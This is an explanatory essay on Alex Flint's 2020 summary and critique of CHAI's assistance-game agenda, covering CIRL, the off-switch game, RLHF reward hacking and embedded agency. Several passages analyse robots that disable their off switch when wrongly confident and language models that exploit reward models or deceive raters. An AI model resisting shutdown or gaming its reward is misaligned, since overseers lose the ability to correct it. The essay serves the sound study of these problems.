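# Alex Flint's 2020 summary and critique of CHAI's research agenda

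## What CHAI proposed between 2016 and 2020, and how Flint summarised it

Alex Flint published "Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words" on 17 June 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Flint had just attended CHAI's annual workshop and came away with the clearest picture yet of the centre's technical agenda. It was the fourth annual workshop and, because of COVID-19, the first held online. CHAI (2020) counted around 150 attendees, up from 30 in 2017.

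Half of the post describes CHAI's proposal to rebuild AI around machines that do not know in advance what people want. The other half criticises the proposal for still treating both humans and machines as agents with objectives. LessWrong later curated the post, which means the site promoted it to readers, because nobody seemed to have written up the approach in this way before.

### The standard model and the three principles

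CHAI's argument starts by criticising what it calls the standard model of AI design, in which people give the machine a complete, fixed objective at the start and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner gets a destination and a penalty for each road, and returns the route with the lowest total penalty. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function (a rule that scores how good each action is in each situation) and learns to collect as much reward as it can. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) finds the same approach in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics.

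People are bad at writing objectives down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Such mistakes do more harm when machines are more capable, and these machines also have a reason to resist correction, since they cannot achieve their goals once switched off. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, an account of CHAI's first four years, argues that social media feeds already show the problem. Their algorithms pursue a fixed objective such as "engagement", and he thinks this has pushed users towards extremes.

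Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles to replace the standard model. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, quotes them in a newsletter summary of the book. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Evidence about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

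"Behaviour" is very broad here. Russell counts commands and requests, but also inaction, artefacts and social structures.

A machine that is unsure which of several reward functions is right, and can never find out, may as well pursue their average. It will then behave exactly like a machine with a known objective. The uncertainty matters once more evidence can arrive, because the machine may then do better by waiting, watching or asking. Russell therefore locates the main difference between the two models in the flow of preference information from humans to machines at "run-time", when the machine is already at work.

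### The assistance game

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a machine, uncertain what a human wants, must find out and act on it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) was the first mathematical formulation of this idea. It is named after inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning alone. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, rather than to get coffee for its owner. The technique also assumes that the person behaves as if no robot were present, but someone who wants the robot to make coffee tomorrow should slow down today, explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are.

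CIRL deals with both by putting the human and the robot into one game. It consists of:

- a set of world states, *s*;
- a set of actions for the human, *h*, and another for the robot, *r*;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, from which comes one value, θ, that only the human sees;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
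- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are chosen at random. Only the human learns θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At each step, the players observe the state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the same reward, and the state changes. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

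Because the human and the robot receive the same payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without rules that require either. In one of the paper's toy problems, a human makes two office items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. The robot can conclude only that θ exceeds one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot reads this as a sign of near indifference, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human's two items are worth 0.02 less than two paperclips, but the robot's items are worth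 4.1 more.

Games in which the players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) explains the reduction with a kitchen example. θ is the recipe the human has in mind, and both players receive a reward of 1 if they prepare it. The single decision-maker is an imagined coordinator who does not know the recipe. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "chop if it is salad, boil water if it is pasta", and then learns about the recipe from what the human does.

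The hidden state is the world state together with θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. The reduction also means that the robot can play optimally while remembering nothing of the past except its current belief about θ. The reduced problem can still be very hard, since the coordinator has a huge number of rules to choose from. The solution is the best the pair could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand, which a person and a newly bought robot have not done.

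### The off-switch game

CHAI's best-known result within this framework concerns shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which the robot moves first. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and defer to the human, who then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

In an invented example, the robot believes its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

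| Robot's choice | Action is worth +10 | Action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 8 | −4 | 3.2 |

Deferring does best because the human's decision carries information about whether the action is good. If lightning tripped the switch at random instead, deferring would be worth some fraction of −2, which is no better than switching off. With these payoffs, deferring to even a fallible human beats switching off as long as the human errs less than about 43% of the time.

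If the robot is instead wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 8 from deferring to the human, who errs 20% of the time, so it acts. With the same payoffs and the same human, acting at once still has the higher expected value by the robot's own estimate whenever its confidence in the +10 is above about 89%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot with no uncertainty, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

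The flat 20% simplifies how the paper treats human error. The paper uses noisy rationality, which models a human who has a fixed goal and usually, but not always, picks the better option. The probability that this human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is, so errors become rarer as the stakes rise. At β = 5, the human wrongly blocks the +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action less than 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.1. The model is rather flattering, since people do make serious mistakes about important matters, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "a very simple kind of suboptimality".

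"The Off-Switch Game" does not conclude that robots should always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot make a robot safe by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its user wants cannot find anything useful to propose.

Misplaced certainty is the more serious difficulty, and CHAI has conceded it. Russell writes that a machine with a misspecified prior (starting beliefs that leave out or misjudge the truth) can come to think it knows human preferences perfectly, and can then resist shutdown. Ryan Carey had raised this objection in an earlier paper, arguing that an off switch is a last resort and so should work precisely when the machine's beliefs are wrong. Shah agreed that such a machine would probably disobey, but also had a smaller complaint,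 that the game stops after one decision. If it continued, a robot might disable the switch, do something it was confident was harmless, and watch the human until it understood why they had wanted to switch it off, which Shah thought was hardly a catastrophe.

Later work has kept the basic pattern. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human communicate preferences to the robot before the robot decides. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it might disable it.

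All of these results assume that the human's choices at least roughly follow a utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a key assumption, and the second half of Flint's post questions it.

### Flint's account of the agenda

Flint's post contains none of this mathematics. It introduces the agenda by asking why information about the human's objective should reach the machine in a single transfer and then stay fixed permanently. In a search problem, that transfer consists of a graph, a cost for each edge and a goal state. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, it consists of the dataset. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also treats a dataset as a way of specifying an objective. A set of images labelled "cat" and "dog" is an abstract description of the behaviour someone wants, and the learning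 algorithm turns it into a working program, much as a compiler does with source code.

Flint then lists other interaction patterns, or ways for the machine to get information about the objective. The human can watch the machine and give feedback as it works. The machine can ask questions, or observe the human and deduce the objective. Flint describes an assistance game as any setting in which the machine has to work out what the human wants and then provide it. The researcher's job is then to find interaction patterns that quickly give the machine a good picture of the human's wishes.

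This fits closely with what people at CHAI were writing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), posted that February, gave a common mathematical treatment of such patterns. It treats demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and turning it off as choices the human makes, often implicitly, in light of the reward, so each is evidence about that reward.

The standard model is then a special case in which the machine receives everything it will ever learn about the objective at the start. Flint thinks this makes it both attractive and dangerous, because the machine never has to doubt what the human wants. CHAI describes the relation between the two models in the same way, and Russell calls the new one "strictly more general". In 2022 he set out the programme that Flint had found so exciting, which was to go through search, game playing, planning, reinforcement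 learning and the rest, and rebuild each field without the assumption of a known objective. A route planner of the new kind might begin unsure how much its user minds toll roads, and learn by asking or by noticing which routes the user turns down.

Flint is less exact about CIRL. The post rightly warns readers not to mistake it for the whole agenda, but describes it too narrowly, as one approach to one kind of assistance game, in which the machine observes demonstrations by a human who has an incentive to make them useful. That fairly describes the paper's section on apprenticeship, which includes the paperclip example, but the general definition allows the human to take any actions, not only demonstrations. CHAI's own usage also differs from Flint's. For Russell, "CIRL game" is the older name for an assistance game, which is only one formal version of the new model. Hadfield-Menell calls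 CIRL the base case of assistance games.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts

In an aside, Flint wonders whether reinforcement learning is already an assistance game. Its early literature described a person rewarding or punishing the machine as it learned, which sounds like an interaction pattern. Flint notes that in modern practice a program written before training usually supplies the reward, so the method fits the standard model. Flint adds that these systems do not really maintain uncertainty about what the human wants, and will take control of the reward signal if they can.

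Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now the dominant way to turn a language model into an assistant, is a good test of this. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

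People are back in the process, but mostly before the optimisation starts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, identifies a central tension: "the objective is first estimated from data and then optimized adaptively". The second step is very close to the standard model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual reward model returns a single number, with no indication of how far to trust it. The result is reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model and earns high scores for padded or flattering answers. This is milder than seizing the reward signal, but it has the same cause. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper co-written by Russell, adds that raters can be fooled, which rewards deception. It also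 notes that training for highly rated single replies discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

Flint's verdict holds up well, with one amendment. Comparing two answers is a good interaction pattern, and Jeon and colleagues include comparisons in their scheme. The problem with standard RLHF is that the machine does not stay uncertain afterwards. Some researchers now try to restore that uncertainty by training several reward models and lowering the score of any response on which they disagree. If eight out of ten models give an answer a high score and two give it a low one, plain averaging keeps most of the high score, while the most cautious rule uses the lowest of the ten. Hahami and colleagues show that these rules are versions of one formula, which in the simplest case subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. This makes a system wary of doubtful answers,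 but it does not by itself give the system a reason to ask the user, which an assistance game would add.

### Shah's corrections

In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah called it a great summary but noted that assistance games are the agenda Russell talks about most, while others at CHAI study situations with many humans or many AI systems. Shah pointed to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which was only days old. In it, Critch and Krueger (2020) review twenty-nine research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction, and sort them by whether one or many humans delegate to one or many AI systems. Twelve concern one human with one system, the case that CIRL describes. Flint accepted the correction and promised to link to ARCHES.

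The omission matters because CHAI's report addresses two problems that the game with one human and one robot leaves out. Russell says the game can also represent humanity and all its machines, each treated as a single unit. But this ignores how to weigh different people's interests, and what happens when separately designed machines with no prior reason to cooperate interact. The report describes early results on both problems and names interactions among independent AI systems as a major and understudied source of risk.

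Shah also disagreed about where the value of CIRL lies, placing it in the formalism, which defines the assistance game for decisions made over many steps. Shah saw the 2016 paper's algorithm and teaching results as examples of what the formalism makes possible, and believed that most of CHAI held a similar view. Flint found this helpful, and explained that the post's warning was for people who thought of CHAI as "the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning lab".

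Later research supports Shah on this point. Laidlaw and colleagues keep the 2016 definition almost unchanged, including the shared reward and the θ that only the human knows at the start, but they solve the game with an entirely different algorithm that combines a neural network with the kind of search used in game-playing programs. Their assistant helps build houses in an environment based on the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures the human has in mind. Earlier studies had dealt with fewer than twenty goals. A simulated human completed about 71% of the goal with 200 building actions when working alone, and about 80% with 158 when the assistant helped. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again with Russell, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms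 for a version in which the human and the assistant play repeatedly and the assistant sees only what the human does.

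## June 2020: the objection that humans and machines are not really agents, and the replies

The second half of Flint's post questions the assumption that humans and machines can both be described as agents with objectives. An agent here is a decision-maker that is separate from its environment, receives observations and chooses actions. The assistance game has this form, with two players and a world outside them.

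When a reader asked whether this half of the post described CHAI's agenda or Flint's own opinion, Flint replied that it was a personal take "from an embedded agency perspective". Embedded agency is the study of decision-makers that are physical parts of the world they reason about. Its best-known advocates work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so Flint was using ideas from one school of AI safety research to criticise another. The post applies these ideas to a rainforest, a human and a machine.

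### The rainforest

Suppose someone wants to build a machine that assists a rainforest. The plants and animals spend much of their energy competing with each other, so the forest as a whole does not behave as if it had unified objectives. Yet people can clearly do it great damage, for instance by felling a large area or releasing a synthetic pathogen, and can protect it by preventing such damage. Flint asks whether an AI system should be able to watch a rainforest and work out what would help it.

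Shah did not find this very compelling. In Shah's view, "help X" means something only if you see X as pursuing a goal, so helping a rainforest means modelling it as an agent, figuring out what it is "trying to do" and helping with that. Helping a rainforest could also mean doing what environmentalists want, but that would be a fact about human desires. Shah conceded that a reward function might be the wrong mathematics for a rainforest.

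Flint replied with more cases. People can help a country, with economic advice or military assistance, in a way that goes beyond helping each citizen separately. They might also help a jellyfish or an amoeba, though Flint admitted that one could perhaps impute goals to those. Helping a tree seemed straightforward, since people can bring it water and nutrients, clean the parasites off its bark and cut away the dead branches, but he questioned whether a tree really has goals.

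Shah thought it reasonable in every case to take an "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. A tree takes in water and nutrients and produces fruit and seeds, which would not happen at random, so helping it means making it more successful at these things. Ideally one would work out a country's goal before trying to help it, but countries are very complex. Shah suggested that money and military power would probably help anyway, because they are useful for almost any goal.

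Shah makes the stronger case on whether helping needs some standard of success. Flint's examples of damage would count as damage by almost any standard. But if a disease killed the most common tree and let twenty rarer species spread, a machine would have to know whether a good forest is one with many species or one that stays as it was, and it couldn't learn that by watching the forest. The standard need not be a goal that the forest has, though. An observer who judges a tree by its seeds rather than its lifespan has chosen a standard for it. The shortcut for countries involves a similar choice, since weapons help whoever controls the army, possibly against everyone else.

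Russell's principles concern only human preferences, so the rainforest is also not a direct counterexample to CHAI's proposal. A machine built on those principles would protect a forest because people want it protected. The example matters more as an analogy for people, which is how the LessWrong user Raemon took it. Raemon agreed that trying to help a rainforest sounds a bit nonsensical, but worried that helping a human might turn out to be "not (much) less nonsensical". People can write down their goals and notice inconsistencies in them, which gives a machine an easier start, but Raemon did not think this was very reliable.

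Shah accepted that helping takes some interpretation, and that matters become less clear in more extreme situations. But Shah thought that with anything roughly like an agent, it should not be too hard "to add some value and not cause massive harm". That is plausible for a machine that plans someone's meals, but less reassuring for one that reorganises an economy, where the situations would be extreme and people's goals would conflict.

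### The human

Flint calls the agent model a compact and useful description of people "at a certain resolution", but says that people are not unitary agents at all when looked at more closely. Flint asks what the next most detailed model would be, and whether machines could play assistance games with it, but does not suggest one.

People could fail to fit the agent model in two ways. They might have fixed goals but make mistakes, like someone who wants to eat well but gives in to cake once a week. Noisy rationality, the model of human error in the off-switch game, allows for this. They might also have no single set of goals. Someone who wanted sweet food at twenty and healthy food at thirty wasn't necessarily making a mistake at either age, but noisy rationality can only describe the change as a run of errors.

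Shah replied that all models are wrong and some are useful. Shah expected any system anyone builds to have some misspecification (hypotheses that leave out the truth), and so wanted to hear "how exactly it will misbehave" before caring about it. Flint called this a very fair request and hoped to write more about it. Shah agreed that a strict agent assumption seems bad, most notably because it makes changing preferences hard to model.

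An invented example shows one way such a machine could misbehave. A machine that plans someone's meals considers only two hypotheses, "always prefers sweet" and "always prefers healthy", and initially assigns them equal probability. Under each hypothesis, the person picks the preferred kind of food 80% of the time. The person picks sweet food 60 times in a row, then comes to prefer healthy food and picks it 40 times in a row.

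Each sweet choice multiplies the odds in favour of "always prefers sweet" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each healthy choice divides them by 4. After all 100 choices the odds are

4^60 / 4^40 = 4^20 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12.

The machine now assigns odds of about a trillion to one that the person prefers sweet food, and it treats the last 40 meals as mistakes. Another 20 healthy choices in a row would only bring the odds back to even.

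This is awkward for CHAI in particular, because the meal planner is now far more confident than the robot in the off-switch example had to be to stop deferring. It will order dessert without asking, and if the person objects, it can treat the objection as one of the 20% of choices it expects to be wrong.

The machine's favoured hypothesis also fits the evidence badly. It predicts about 20 healthy choices in 100, give or take 4, and the person made 40. A statistician would notice the mismatch, but the machine only compares its hypotheses with each other, and "always prefers healthy" fits even worse. *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the field by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), lists what can go wrong when none of the hypotheses is true. For instance, beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and estimates of hidden quantities can be bad, which matters here because what a person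 wants is a hidden quantity.

The obvious fix is for the machine to allow for changes in the person's preference. Suppose it assumes a 1% chance, before each choice, that the preference has flipped. After the 60 sweet choices, three healthy ones raise the probability it assigns to a flip to slightly above 50%, and five raise it to about 94%.

But the repaired machine also detects changes that never happened. Someone who always prefers sweet food but chooses healthy food by mistake 20% of the time has about a 47% chance of making three healthy choices in a row at least once in 100 choices. Each such run will lead the machine to infer, at least briefly, that the person's preference has changed. The machine's estimates also go out of date. Even if it assigns a 100% probability today to the person preferring healthy food, it assigns only a 57% probability to them preferring it 100 choices from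 now.

Shah recognised this drawback. A machine with a richer idea of "preferences" could learn that Alice prefers sweet things from 2000 to 2010 and healthy things from 2010 to 2020. This description fits the past perfectly but may not generalise, since it gives no guidance about 2021.

Shah's concession also covers only change over time, while Flint's point that people are not unitary is broader. If someone who wanted both things all along made the same 60 sweet and 40 healthy choices in a jumbled order, the original machine would reach the same odds of a trillion to one. The repaired machine would keep treating the choices as possible signs of changed preferences, even though the person's mixed feelings had stayed the same. A better statistical model, such as one in which the person weighs two aims against each other, could fix some of this, but no statistical model can decide which aim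 the machine should serve when the person regrets one of them.

### The machine

Finally, Flint argues that describing an AI system as an agent is also only approximate, because the system runs on hardware made of the same stuff as the rest of the world. Flint predicts that more powerful systems will build more detailed models of the world, discover their own computing infrastructure and start to reason about it. They will then face the paradoxes that arise when something can accurately predict its own behaviour. Flint concludes that such systems are likely to misbehave if their designers have left "no line of retreat" from the agent assumption.

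Demski and Garrabrant explain the background with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so other things can alter her and she can alter herself.

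Most theories of rational action describe Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so an environment that contains AIXI is not among those it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees therefore do not apply when the world contains a second AIXI. CHAI's robot is closer to Alexei than to Emmy, since the game lists its possible actions in advance and places it outside the world state.

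The five-and-ten problem shows how self-knowledge can cause trouble. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its small world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches at length for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

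The agent takes the $5, even though this seems foolproof. The trouble comes from the sentence S: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof, concludes that $5 is better than $0 and takes the $5.
2. S is then true. The agent took the $5 and got $5, so the first half holds. The second half holds because, in formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take the $10.
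3. The agent can work through these steps itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
5. So there is a proof of S after all. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent is wrong about what taking the $10 would have brought, but it never finds out because it never takes the $10. Ordinary probability has a related problem. Calculating the probable consequences of an action requires dividing by the probability of that action, so an agent that knows it will not take the $10 has to divide by zero.

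One contributor to an online thread, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objected that, on one reading, this agent's design guarantees that it gets at most $5, so its behaviour is not very strange. The objection has some merit. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because the agent takes the $5 only when it finds a proof and otherwise takes the $10. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first, and then took whichever bill they favoured, would get the $10 here. The problem returns when the world is harder to predict, because the genuine proof gets longer while the misleading one can stay short.

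Adding uncertainty often does not help either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still go wrong when reasoning about that case. Another idea is to make the agent occasionally take an action it did not expect to take and learn from the result. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this remedy for agents that reason with probabilities, which can make the same mistake. But an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone applying to be a security guard might get away with a single random theft, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character would not hire a person who steals whenever it is profitable.

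*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, proposes a neater fix. The agent imagines a version of itself that simply takes a given bill, and looks for proofs about that version. This removes the loop, because nothing the agent proves can affect what the imagined version does. A commenter agreed that this works here, but said it is basically causal decision theory, which judges an action by imagining an intervention that sets it and tracing the effects. It might therefore fail on harder problems that the proof-searching approach was meant to solve.

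So the paradox is real, at least for some designs, but Flint asserts without argument that it leads to misbehaviour. He does not say which kind of system would go wrong, or what it would do. An agent that takes $5 instead of $10 has made a bad choice, but a bad choice need not be harmful, and a system that often reasoned like this would be less capable in general, including of doing harm.

The people who developed these puzzles do not make Flint's prediction either. Demski and Garrabrant write that they study agents that know their own actions because the puzzle reveals a confusion about what it means to choose, not because they worry that intelligent machines will run into this problem. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), which ends the series, mostly does not link such puzzles directly to particular AI failures. It does support Flint's premise, since it calls the separation of agent and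 world an approximation "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems get smarter". But it concludes, more modestly than Flint, that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts are in a bad position.

Later theory has not closed the gap. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove that AIXI fails in the ways people commonly claim. They studied a variant that predicts its own actions in the same way as everything else, and showed that it can fail to learn an extremely simple world where the reward just copies the action. But their proof lets an adversary choose the actions. An agent that chooses its own might never produce the sequence that causes the failure, so they do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also note that an earlier variant, reflective AIXI, avoids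 these problems because it can consider worlds containing agents like itself, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

Flint's prediction also depends on machines becoming good at predicting themselves, and language models are still poor at it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model setups to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves worked just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

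A model can get around this by consulting a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances, but can find out by sending the altered question to their own API. This is a kind of accurate self-prediction, and it reduced bias instead of causing a breakdown. However, it does not test Flint's worry directly, because the copy answers a different question and its answer does not depend on the model's prediction.

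### Using the agent model twice

Flint's best reply to Shah's "all models are wrong" was that CHAI's approach uses the agent model twice. Designers use it to understand the AI systems they build, and the systems use it to understand humans. Designers can revise their understanding when it stops fitting, but a machine can revise its understanding of what a human is only if its designers have worked out how to make that assumption "updateable in the algorithms we deploy". A programmer looking through the meal planner's records would soon see that the person had changed, but the original machine could not, because neither of its two hypotheses allows for change.

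Shah agreed that the criticism would be correct if the plan were to "literally run an optimal strategy pair" for CIRL. The most glaring problem would be that CIRL assumes a fixed reward function, while humans change over time. But Shah saw no reason why the criticism should apply to the "default" intelligent AI system. Shah agreed with people close to MIRI, who often say that the AI will know what you want and just not care. On this view, an intelligent system will be competent enough to help people even if their goals are untidy, and the difficulty is making it want to help.

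This is a good defence of intelligent systems in general, but a weaker one of CHAI's proposal. A system can learn that people change and still pursue an objective that doesn't allow for change, because learning a fact does not make the system act on it. In CIRL, the motive to help comes from the shared reward function, so what the machine learns about people affects its aims only through the possible rewards that its designers included. The off-switch results also depend on the formal game, so they do not automatically apply to a system that avoids Flint's criticism by learning a looser idea of what it means to help someone. Shah expected that researchers could generalise the mathematics beyond agents, but in June 2020 nobody in the exchange had shown how.

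## Late 2020 and 2021: CHAI's plans and Flint's longer case against the agent model

Flint posted *The ground of optimization* on 20 June 2020, three days after the post on CHAI. In the earlier post he had only asked for a description of forests, people and machines that does not start by splitting the world into an agent and its environment. *The ground of optimization* goes some way towards providing one.

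### Optimizing systems

Flint's basic unit is the optimizing system, a physical system that tends towards a small set of states from many starting points, despite disturbances along the way. Describing one takes four things. The configuration space contains every possible arrangement of the system's parts. The target set is the small group of arrangements it tends towards, and the basin of attraction is the larger group from which it does so. Robustness is the range of disturbances, in both kind and size, that the system can absorb while still tending towards the target set.

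One of Flint's examples is a tree in a sealed block of space, 100 metres on each side, with good soil and air. The configuration space is every way of arranging the atoms in the block, and nearly all of these arrangements are a haze of gas. In the target set, the tree has grown as large as the soil and its own biology allow. The basin includes every arrangement that contains a living tree, even if it is only a seed. The system is very robust, since someone can move the soil, strip off leaves or even cut through the trunk at its base, and the tree will sprout again. Moving billiard balls have no such tendency, because nudging one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest.

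No separate part of the tree does the optimizing. When a robot moves a vase, by contrast, an observer can point to the robot as the optimizer and the vase as the thing it works on. Flint calls this separation "duality" and treats it as a matter of degree. Agents with goals are then a special case of a larger class that also includes trees.

The essay also suggests what it means to harm something that has no goals. A system pushed out of its basin no longer moves toward its old target. Flint says such a system "dies", and defines an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

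### What it means to help an optimizing system

Shah had argued that "help X" means something only if you see X as pursuing a goal. After reading the essay, Shah changed this to seeing X as an optimizing system, and added that this was perhaps Flint's point all along. They had disagreed partly over the word "agent", which Shah usually used to mean something like what Flint now called an optimizing system. Shah also thought that only the current mathematical form of CHAI's agenda might depend on the agent assumption, and would not be surprised if the work could be generalised to optimizing systems. Flint found this plausible and "very encouraging".

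In the comments on the new essay, Flint sketched what part of such a generalisation might look like. In a system that contains a person trying to get something done, an aligned AI is an object that can join the system without changing its target set, and that changes only how quickly or reliably the system reaches that set. This definition of assistance is attractive because it needs no reward function.

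However, a target set describes where people end up, even when they want to be somewhere else. Suppose a smoker tries to quit every January and is smoking again by March, whatever friends do to help. The smoker and their surroundings tend robustly towards smoking. A machine that supplied cigarettes in February would leave the target set unchanged and so count as aligned, while a machine that helped the person quit would not. Shah had already criticized the framework for leaving out motivation, goals and trying.

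The definition works better for a rainforest. If a storm fells a few trees, forest grows back, but if people clear a large enough area, the land may turn into grassland and stay that way. Helping the forest could then mean keeping it away from its rim, which explains why Flint's examples count as damage without giving the forest a goal. But an observer still has to choose the target set. In the earlier tree disease example, the forest is fine if the target is "land covered by trees", but it has gone over the rim if the target is "this mix of species".

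A tumour passes the same test as the tree. Its target set is the arrangements with a large tumour, and its basin includes any arrangement with enough living cancer cells and a blood supply. If a surgeon removes 99% of a tumour that doubles in size every 100 days, the remainder will grow back to the original size in less than two years. The tumour may eventually kill its host and stop growing, but Flint counts a system that tends towards its target up to some chosen time.

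The patient is an optimizing system too, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the patient to the tumour. A doctor sides with the patient because the patient can suffer and wants to live, but neither is part of the definition. Shah's restatement concerns what helping means, not who deserves help, so this is not an objection to it. But if CHAI generalised its theory of assistance to all optimizing systems, it would lose Russell's first principle, that the machine should serve humans, and would need to add back some principle about whom to serve.

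A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* later pointed out on LessWrong that Flint's definition is close to what mathematicians call an attractor, and that using it to define AI risk would mean including pandemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer thought that learning sets agents apart, because an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Flint's concept leaves this out, so it cannot replace the agent model on its own.

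Flint told Raemon that it might be possible to help a living thing without using agent concepts at all, but admitted, "I definitely don't know how to do this".

### CHAI's plans in September 2020

CHAI was already working on some of these problems. Russell's progress report of 30 September 2020 lists five papers on assistance games in which the human follows a more realistic model of decision-making instead of being perfectly rational. In one, the human deliberately teaches the robot, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting the human's actions. The other four were first attempts at assistance games with actual people. They confirmed that people are more complex than simple models allow, but also that progress is possible.

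Two more papers deal with misspecification, which the report calls "somewhat inevitable" when a machine learns goals from physical behaviour. The machine may be wrong about how the person makes decisions, or the person's true objective may not be among those it considers. One paper tries to measure the second kind of error in robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. Such a measure would help with the overconfident meal planner described earlier.

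Russell also asks whether a universal prior, a set of starting beliefs broad enough to cover any human preferences, could avoid misspecification altogether. He suspects a trade-off between usefulness and safety. Strong starting beliefs can make a machine useful quickly but are more likely to rule out the truth, while weak ones rule out little but leave the machine needing much more evidence before it can do anything useful.

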